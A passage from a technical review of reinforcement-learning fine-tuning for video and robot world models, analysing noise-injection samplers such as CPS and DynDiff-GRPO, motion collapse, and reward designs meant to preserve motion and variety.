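z_s = (1 − s)·x̂ + s·cos(ηπ/2)·ε̂ + s·sin(ηπ/2)·w

where w is fresh noise and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old noise it replaces. The squares of the two noise weights always add up to s², so the total noise level is correct. At η = 0 this is the ODE, and at η = 1 all the noise is fresh.

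Wang and Yu say they want groups of highly diverse samples, and a larger η produces more fresh noise, so CPS is not designed to be a low-noise method. Unlike the alternative proposed by Li and colleagues, CPS uses the same η everywhere in the picture.

### How DynDiff-GRPO adds noise where things move

Because the motion in a robot video should vary but the table should not, Li and colleagues designed DynDiff-GRPO to add more noise to the moving regions. At each denoising step it starts from the network's velocity estimate, u, and calculates the same two estimates as CPS:

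x̂ = z_t − t·u and ε̂ = z_t + (1 − t)·u

Here x̂ is an estimate of the clean latent of the whole video. DynDiff-GRPO subtracts each frame of x̂ from the next, which leaves large values where something moves. It then subtracts the average difference across each frame, so a change that affects the whole picture equally cancels out. Finally, it rescales the magnitude of what remains to get a motion map, D.

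A second map, B, is 1 wherever D is above its 55th percentile and 0 elsewhere. The two maps form a mask:

M = 0.6 + 0.4·(0.5·D + 0.5·B)

If D runs from 0 to 1, a motionless patch of table has M = 0.6 and the fastest-moving part of the gripper has M = 1. The next latent is

z_s = (1 − s)·x̂ + s·√(1 − M²)·ε̂ + s·M·w

This is the CPS formula with a separate noise setting for every location. Even the table receives 60% of the maximum fresh noise.

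The last step is to correct the probability calculation. CPS uses only the squared distance between the sampled latent and the centre of the bell curve, because the curve has the same width everywhere. With a mask, the width varies. A deviation of 0.1 is one standard deviation where the width is 0.1 but two where it is 0.05, and so much less likely there. The mask also depends on the model's own estimate x̂, so the widths can change when the model changes. DynDiff-GRPO therefore uses the full formula for a bell curve:

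log p = −Σ_j [ d_j²/(2σ_j²) + log σ_j + log √(2π) ]

where d_j is the deviation at location j and σ_j = s·M_j is the width there.

The mask is limited as a way to find new behaviour because it adds noise where the model already predicts motion. If the model predicts that the arm will stay still, the arm gets little extra noise. The mask also marks about 45% of locations as moving in every video, because B uses a percentile. In a nearly still video, many of those locations would contain only flicker.

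DynDiff-GRPO also keeps much of the caution it criticises. It caps advantages at 2.5, compared with the 5 it says earlier work usually used, and applies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5. The reference is a snapshot that training uses for only two update steps, so the penalty limits the speed of change more than the total distance. The penalty formula divides the change in the centre of the bell curve by the curve's width, then squares the result, so the same change is penalised only 36% as much where M = 1 as where M = 0.6. In effect, the penalty is weaker around moving objects than elsewhere.

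### Results on robot world models

Li and colleagues trained three robot world models with DynDiff-GRPO and their own reward agent. On PAI-Bench's robotics questions, the domain score rose by 0.80 points for Cosmos-Predict2.5, 3.08 for Kairos-3.0-Robot and 2.88 for Kairos 3.1. They also compared several versions of the training method on Kairos-3.0-Robot.

| Version of Kairos-3.0-Robot | Domain score |
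|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.87 |
| DynDiff-GRPO with a displaced mask | 83.25 |
| CPS | 84.03 |
| DynDiff-GRPO | 85.63 |
| DynDiff-GRPO, trained and tested at 640 × 820 pixels | 85.60 |
| The same model, tested at 720 × 960 pixels | 86.95 |

The most informative comparison is with the displaced mask, which puts the extra noise in the wrong places. It scored 2.38 points lower than the correct mask and also lower than CPS. More noise alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit of DynDiff-GRPO, and the noise's location seems to matter.

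The differences are still small. The 1.60-point advantage over CPS is about 15 of the 913 answers. If the two models' results differed on a tenth of the questions, chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Results also vary with the random seed, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a second run of each method could change the order.

The gain of 3.08 points is based on the score of 86.95 in the last row, which includes 1.35 points from testing the same trained model on larger frames. Unless the untrained model was also tested at 720 × 960, the gain overstates the effect of reinforcement learning.

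For Cosmos-Predict2.5, most of the improvement was in picture quality. The reported scores imply that quality rose by 1.86 points, more than twice the rise in the domain score. For Kairos-3.0-Robot, quality was almost unchanged.

The two versions of the paper also name different judge models, yet both give domain scores of 84.41 for the trained Cosmos-Predict2.5 and 86.95 for the trained Kairos-3.0-Robot. Two judges are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on both models, so at least one version probably names the wrong judge. This matters because the June version names the same model as both the judge and the reward.

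### Did the trained models become more varied?

Li and colleagues measured the feature distance between rollouts during training and found it consistently higher with DynDiff-GRPO than with CPS, as they intended. This doesn't show that training made the model's behaviour more varied, because extra sampler noise makes videos with a shared starting noise differ more even if the network learns nothing. Comparing the two methods at the start of training, before their networks diverge, would show how much of the difference comes from the sampler alone.

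More sampler noise can also reduce the overall range of outputs. Zou and colleagues prove this for CPS-type steps, which DynDiff-GRPO also uses. The estimate x̂ is an average over all the clean videos that could have produced the current latent, so building the next latent from x̂ discards some of the differences between them. By their argument, a step from noise level 0.5 to 0.4 loses variance equal to about 8% of the remaining uncertainty about the clean video where M = 0.6, and 36% where M = 1. The loss is largest where DynDiff-GRPO adds the most noise. Videos generated from the same starting noise can therefore differ more from each other while the sampler's overall range shrinks.

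Li and colleagues report no comparison of the trained models under the same ordinary sampler, without the mask, so their results don't show that DynDiff-GRPO leaves a model with more ways to lift a can.

They also don't report how much the videos move, but subject consistency for Kairos-3.0-Robot fell from 93.32 to 91.11 after training. Less motion would normally raise that score, so motion collapse seems unlikely, although flicker or deformation could also have lowered it.

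### Old variety and new variety

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of variety. Keeping the model close to its starting point protects behaviours it already has, while exploration can find behaviours it rarely or never shows.

Suppose the starting model lifts the can from above in 60% of its videos, from the left in 5% and from behind in 0.1%, and all three earn the same reward. In the ideal case, a KL penalty to this model preserves these proportions, with one lift from the left for every 12 from above, but only one from behind for every 600. The lift from behind also appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16 videos, so training can almost never reinforce it.

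If extra noise made the lift from behind appear in 2% of rollouts, it would occur in about 28% of groups. Training could then reinforce it regularly, but the finished model would not necessarily show more variety, because reward maximisation can still settle on one behaviour. If the scorer rated the new lift slightly higher, for example, the model might switch to it and stop lifting from above.

Keeping a model close to its starting point can therefore keep its behaviour narrow, as Li and colleagues argue, especially if the starting model already favoured some behaviours heavily. But their results don't show that it makes behaviour narrower than it was at the start. In He and colleagues' image experiments with GRPO, by contrast, an ordinary KL penalty preserved almost all of the original diversity.

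Preserving old behaviours while allowing new ones would probably require treating parts of the generation process differently, for example by varying the KL penalty between denoising steps. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes DiverseGRPO, which applies a stronger penalty in the early steps, relaxes it later and rewards images in rare clusters. DiverseGRPO raised the Vendi score of image generators by 13% to 18% without reducing quality. In video, however, the early steps also determine the overall motion, so a strong early penalty would protect the original range of movement but make new movements harder to learn.

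Another option is to anchor the model to recorded videos. Liu and colleagues describe DDRL, which uses a forward KL penalty to discourage the model from dropping behaviours found in real data. NVIDIA's continued denoising training on real videos has a similar purpose. Unlike a reference model that training keeps replacing, the recordings do not change when the model loses a behaviour. But they only help preserve the behaviours they contain, so if every recorded lift is from above, the model could still lose the lift from the left.

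## Can a better reward stop it?

Limiting how far a model can move does not fix the flaws in its reward. Engineers can change the reward, and in several experiments on general video generators this prevented or reversed most of the loss of motion. There is far less evidence about variety, which a reward does not measure if it scores each video separately.

### Paying for motion

The most direct remedy is to add the missing quality to the reward. Choi and colleagues take eight pairs of neighbouring frames from each generated video and use RAFT to estimate how far every pixel moves within a pair. They average the fastest 5% of pixels to get m_k, and the motion reward is

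R_motion = (1/8)·Σ min(m_k/τ, 1)

where τ is the threshold that *WorldArena* also uses, about 11 pixels in their Wan2.1 videos. Because of the cap at 1, a video gains nothing by moving faster than the threshold. The motion reward has a weight of 0.7 in a sum with VideoAlign's scores for text alignment (1.5) and motion quality (1.0) and two HPSv3 scores (0.1 each).

Adding this term raised dynamic degree from 5.56 to 75.00 and VBench's overall score from 80.39 to 84.13. Dynamic degree is not a held-out measure, though, because like the reward term, it relies on RAFT and the fastest-moving pixels. Even if it counted only half as much as each of the other six quality dimensions, its rise would add about 4.3 points to the overall score, which gained only 3.7. The other dimensions therefore probably got slightly worse on balance. Classifier-free guidance without training raises the generator's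 dynamic degree to 65.28 and its overall score to 83.10. For someone who would use guidance anyway, training adds about one point overall.

Fu and colleagues added a RAFT-based reward to HPSv3, and dynamic degree still declined, only more slowly. They give neither the formula nor the weight of this term, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The balance between the rewards is one likely cause. In the mixture used by Choi and colleagues, losing all motion lowers the total reward by 0.7, and HPSv3 would have to rise by about 3.5 points to offset this, assuming both HPSv3 terms use the same scale. If HPSv3 had a weight of 1 and the motion term stayed at 0.7, a rise of 0.7 points would be enough.

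The training method may also matter, because on the image-to-video generator SkyReels, only the method of Choi and colleagues increased motion when the reward included a motion term. A fair test of the reward would keep the generator and training method fixed and vary only the weight of the motion term.

Deformation, camera shake or an arm waving beside the can also earns this reward, so a higher motion score does not necessarily mean better motion. The threshold of 11 pixels per frame is also a problem for robots. At 15 frames per second, it equals about 170 pixels per second, fast enough to cross the whole picture in five seconds. A robot carefully lowering a can at 3 pixels per frame would earn about a quarter of the full reward, and a pause to close the gripper would earn almost nothing. Training on this reward could make a robot model show hurried movements that a real robot should not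 copy.

For SkyReels, Choi and colleagues used a version that avoids part of this problem. It subtracts the median movement in each pair of frames, which cancels a steady camera pan. The reward for the remaining movement rises from zero at 3 pixels to its maximum at 5 and returns to zero at 8, so very fast motion gets no reward. The waving arm would still score well if it moved at the right speed.

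### Six rewards at once

Engineers can also give each known fault its own score. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-Video, a video model trained on internet footage and more than 70,000 hours of robot, navigation and first-person video. Its reinforcement learning uses six rewards.

| Reward | How it works |
|---|---|
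| Visual quality | Combines HPSv3 scores from all the frames |
| Text alignment | A vision-language model checks each requested action in the part of the clip where it should happen |
| Dynamic degree | A vision-language model rates the motion from 1 to 5 |
| Motion coherence | Software estimates how fast events unfold and penalises unnatural slow motion |
| Human-motion consistency | A trained judge looks for faults such as deformed hands and extra limbs |
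| Physical plausibility | A judge checks for vanishing or overlapping objects and implausible motion, and whether the task reaches its intended end state |

A vision-language model rates the motion and need not count a shaking camera or a melting object as movement, whereas optical flow would. A separate penalty applies to slow motion. A reward for task completion favours videos in which the arm moves the can over those in which only the arm moves.

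Ma and colleagues normalise each reward separately within a group before adding them:

A_i = Σ_r w_r·(R_r,i − μ_r)/σ_r

Here R_r,i is the score of video i on reward r, μ_r and σ_r are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group, and w_r is its weight. This prevents HPSv3 from dominating just because its numbers are larger, but like the usual GRPO normalisation, it magnifies small differences in score. The motion term can slow a collapse but cannot reverse a complete one, because it contributes nothing when every video in the group is equally still.

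Example frames show fewer distorted arms, duplicated objects and grippers that let go too early after training than before it. The training also included a separate stage with real videos, so these examples don't isolate the effect of the six rewards. Qwen3.6-27B judges both text alignment and dynamic degree, so if it detects an action that didn't happen, both scores could rise.

### Checking actions instead of appearance

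A robot model should show a particular movement, not just any movement. Two methods for world models, RLIR (reinforcement learning with inverse rewards) and EVA, therefore use an inverse dynamics model to recover actions from the generated video. RLIR rewards a video when the recovered actions match those in the prompt. A still video scores badly whenever the prompt includes movement, which removes the easiest route to motion collapse.

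EVA rewards recovered actions that are smooth and stay within the robot's joint limits. A real arm cannot follow a jerky or impossible path, so these are sensible requirements, but an arm that never moves satisfies both perfectly. A simplified reward shows how smoothness can favour smaller movements even when the reward also checks the commanded action. Suppose a video shows the right movement at a fraction c of its proper size. Every acceleration shrinks by the same factor, so a penalty on squared acceleration shrinks to c² of its original value. If the reward also penalises the squared distance from the commanded movement, training minimises

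(1 − c)² + λ·c²

where λ is the relative weight on smoothness. The minimum is at c = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, the highest-scoring arm makes only 80% of the commanded movement, so on a 20-centimetre reach it stops 4 centimetres short of the can.

Designers can avoid this by penalising only accelerations greater than those in real recordings, so that ordinary movement is not penalised. Joint limits already work this way, because small and large movements score the same if both stay within the limits.

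A reward based on the arm's actions has two other weaknesses. It doesn't measure what happens to the object. The generator could also learn to draw details that make the inverse dynamics model, which is itself a neural network, infer the right actions from a badly drawn arm. Checking the finished videos with a second, separately trained inverse dynamics model would help detect this.

*DreamTrue* addresses the first weakness because its reward also covers faults in the objects and in their contact with the robot. Its counterfactual actions add cases where the correct outcome is a failure. If a changed action makes the gripper miss but the video still shows the can rising, the reward can penalise that contact fault. The remaining risk is that training produces a kind of fault absent from the labelled videos.

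In *Wan-R1*'s maze experiments, a program that checked the path gave a useful reward where a learned judge had been fooled. This worked because a program can read a maze's walls, start and goal exactly. A program could check a gripper's path in much the same way, but it can't so easily determine whether the fingers are holding a can.

### A judge that has to show its evidence

The reward agent of Li and colleagues is designed to make that judgement more reliable by collecting evidence in stages. A multimodal language model first describes 32 frames of the video without access to the instruction. A model given the instruction to lift a can may otherwise report a lift that never happened. It separately turns the instruction into a fixed list of required actions, objects, order and outcomes, then compares the list with the video.

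The agent rechecks doubtful points using motion tracks from CoTracker3 and enlarged parts of the frames. It also considers the prediction surprise from WMReward. A final audit checks for requirements that the assessment missed or invented. The agent can revise its assessment up to three times, with the images in view each time.

Fixed rules then turn its verdicts into numbers:

| Quality | Possible values |
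|---|---|
| T, task completion | 1 complete; 0.8 mostly complete; 0.45 partial; 0 failed |
| P, physical plausibility | 1 plausible; 0.75 minor defects; 0.25 major defects |
| V, visual quality | 1 clear; 0.8 slightly degraded; 0.3 badly degraded |

The reward is

R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

In one example, a robot had to open a refrigerator drawer fully with one arm and let go of the handle while the other arm stayed still. The agent found that the drawer had opened to some extent, but the other arm had moved and the gripper was still touching the handle at the end. It gave a score of 0.595, which matches partial completion, plausible physics and a slightly degraded picture:

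(0.70 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.8)(0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.595

The formula alone would still reward the hovering arm. A clear, plausible video in which nothing happens has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, which gives 0.30. The agent therefore uses a gate to set the reward to zero if the evidence establishes failure or the video hides something essential, so blurring the outcome or hiding it behind the arm no longer earns credit. If a tool breaks down or a requirement remains unresolved, the score is left out of training or the agent tries again.

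The gate accounts for most of the agent's strong results on the edited control clips. When Li and colleagues removed only the gate, the number of failed or unjudgeable clips that received a positive reward rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. Removing only the description made without the instruction raised the number to 6.

The agent can still give harmful rewards. A completed task with major physical defects in a clear video earns 0.53, so a video of a can floating up to the gripper could receive that score if the agent accepts the lift as complete. Suppose the other 15 videos in the group show realistic failures and score zero. The floating-can video then gets an advantage of +3.9, which training caps at +2.5. A flawless lift in its place would get the same advantage, because GRPO discards the scale of the rewards. The penalty for bad physics therefore has no effect when a physically impossible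 video is the only one in its group with a positive score.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in the trained robot models came from the agent, because all the main training runs used it. Li and colleagues say that matched training trials and independent human evaluation still need to be done.

### Retraining the reward during training

If the reward model stays fixed, training can keep pushing the generator toward videos that the reward model overrates. *RoboAlign-R1* updated its reward model periodically for this reason, and Su and colleagues' method, CoRe, does so continuously. In each round, CoRe updates the reward head ten times and the generator once.

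The reward head compares three latents at the same noise level. One is a new latent from the generator, g. The others come from two real videos for the same prompt, a preferred one, a, and a less preferred one, b. The head learns by minimising

softplus(ℓ(g) − ℓ(a)) + 0.5·softplus(ℓ(b) − ℓ(a))

where ℓ is the raw score and softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x), which approaches zero as x becomes very negative. The first term teaches the head to rank the preferred real video above the generator's latest output. The second teaches it to rank good real videos above poor ones, such as static or unstable clips. Without the second term, the head could learn only to tell real videos from generated ones, and a realistic still video would score well.

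The generator's training has three parts. A relative target raises the generator's score only until it equals the preferred real video's score. A feature-matching term pulls the generated latent towards that video in the reward model's feature space. The generator also keeps learning by denoising real videos.

The relative target and feature matching are essential. The unanchored variant had neither, aimed for a fixed score of 0.9, and collapsed despite constant retraining. At the higher of two learning rates, its dynamic degree fell from 83.72 to 16.67 in 100 steps. With labelled pairs chosen for their motion, dynamic degree still fell from about 90 to 47 in 100 steps.

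Su and colleagues also compared different targets from a shared starting checkpoint, which had already had 100 generator updates towards the fixed score.

| Generator | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.1 | 96.4 | 67.9 |
| Shared starting checkpoint | 89.6 | 95.6 | 63.8 |
| Further training with the fixed target | 56.9 | 96.7 | 64.1 |
| Further training with the relative target | 69.4 | 95.9 | 65.9 |
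| Relative target and feature matching, two runs | 81.9 and 84.7 | 91.4 and 91.2 | 61.2 and 61.5 |

Su and colleagues conclude that the relative target removes the drift towards static video, because dynamic degree ends near the untrained level. But dynamic degree was 89.6 at the shared checkpoint, so all the versions lost motion during further training, and the full method lost the least. In their main results, CoRe has a dynamic degree of 86.72 and an imaging quality of 64.40, which match neither run in the table.

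The CoRe run was also too short to show whether the method prevents the collapse or only delays it. The final checkpoint had received 200 to 300 generator updates, depending on whether the count comes from the described schedule or the checkpoint's number. At the same learning rate, the unanchored variant still had a dynamic degree of 77.78 after 200 updates and had collapsed by about 550.

Within these limits, CoRe improved the generator. Its total VBench score rose from 83.96 to 84.92, and its physics score on VBench-2.0 rose from 60.0 to 61.03. It is less clear that the reward caused these gains. The reward head gave real and generated latents nearly the same score, about 0.55, and the relative target had no effect in 44% of the generator's updates. Feature matching and continued training on real videos may account for much of the improvement.

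### Adding outside examples

*GraftOOD* keeps the flawed reward and adds videos that show what the reward does not capture. Fu and colleagues collected four videos for each of 2,397 prompts, 9,588 in total, from generators such as Seedance, Kling and Sora. In the main experiment, one group in six uses a prompt from this collection. Four of the eight videos in such a group come from the collection, and the model being trained generates the other four.

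All eight videos enter the same kind of update. For a video with velocity u, the network learns to predict

v_old + a·(u − v_old)

where v_old is the estimate from a slowly updated copy of the network. For the generator's own videos, a depends on how the reward compares with the rest of the group, and outside examples don't affect that comparison. For an outside example, a is always 1, so the target is simply u, as in ordinary training on videos. The reward model never scores these examples during training, so it cannot penalise them for moving.

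Outside examples made up about 8% of the training videos in this setting, but they raised dynamic degree from 4.86 to 44.41, close to the untrained generator's 48.61. HPSv3 fell from 8.10 to 7.32, still well above its original 4.70. The examples and test videos used different prompts, so the generator did not just copy motion from matching examples.

Adding more examples brings back more motion but gives up more of the reward.

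| Groups with outside examples | Examples per group of 8 | Dynamic degree | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.86 | 8.10 |
| 16.7% | 2 | 31.41 | 7.60 |
| 16.7% | 4 | 44.41 | 7.32 |
| 50% | 1 | 46.76 | 7.13 |
| 50% | 4 | 48.68 | 6.68 |

As motion returned in the main setting, VideoAlign's motion-quality score fell from 0.47 to −0.07. An engineer relying on that score would have judged the change a mistake.

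The improvement may come largely from imitation, because many of the examples come from stronger generators and Fu and colleagues do not report a run trained on the examples without any reward. They also required an HPSv3 score above 7 for the first batch of videos, which could exclude good videos whose motion lowers that score. For a robot model, the examples would need to show successful contact, since training on a generated example with a floating can would teach the model the same fault.

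In their separate training stage, Ma and colleagues treat the real clip for each prompt as the good example and every video the model generates for that prompt as a bad one. This avoids a learned reward, but it treats even good generated videos as bad. If the real clip shows a lift from above, training pushes the model away from its own successful lifts from the side, although a penalty for moving away from the original model limits the effect.

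### What these rewards do to variety

These experiments provide almost no direct evidence about how much videos from the same prompt vary. Fu and colleagues measured only motion and quality, Su and colleagues reported no measure of spread for CoRe, and Li and colleagues compared samplers rather than rewards. The discussion below is therefore based on how the rewards work.

Coarse scores can help because the ideal optimum under a KL penalty keeps behaviours that earn equal rewards in their original proportions. The reward agent gives 1.0 to every clear, plausible and complete lift, whether the arm comes from above or from the side. A continuous scorer would usually give one direction slightly more. The capped motion reward of Choi and colleagues helps in a similar way because all movements above the threshold earn the same amount.

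But a consistent difference of one category can matter a lot. If lifts from behind always look slightly degraded, they score 0.98, and at β = 0.02 the ideal optimum makes them about 2.7 times rarer than lifts from above. If the agent always sees a minor physical defect in them, they score 0.83 and become about 4,600 times rarer. If the arm hides the can from the camera, the gate could remove these lifts completely, because the agent gives zero when it cannot see the outcome. A reward that requires visible evidence may therefore favour behaviours that are easy to film.

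CoRe's feature matching could narrow the model more directly. Su and colleagues found that it makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the real video for each prompt. With one real video per prompt, this encourages every sample for that prompt to show the same motion. *GraftOOD* has four examples per prompt, so it could teach several ways of doing a task if the examples were chosen to differ.

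With action matching, the variety to protect is between commands, and *DreamTrue*'s counterfactual actions should help to preserve it.

To protect variety directly, the reward has to depend on the other videos in the group. The frequency correction of Sinha and colleagues does this, but for video it needs a rule for sorting outcomes. The reward agent already produces much of the information needed for such a rule. Training could use its motion tracks to sort successful lifts by direction and grasp, then give the rarer kinds a larger share of the reward. The sorting should come after the gate, so that a rare failure is not rewarded for being unusual.
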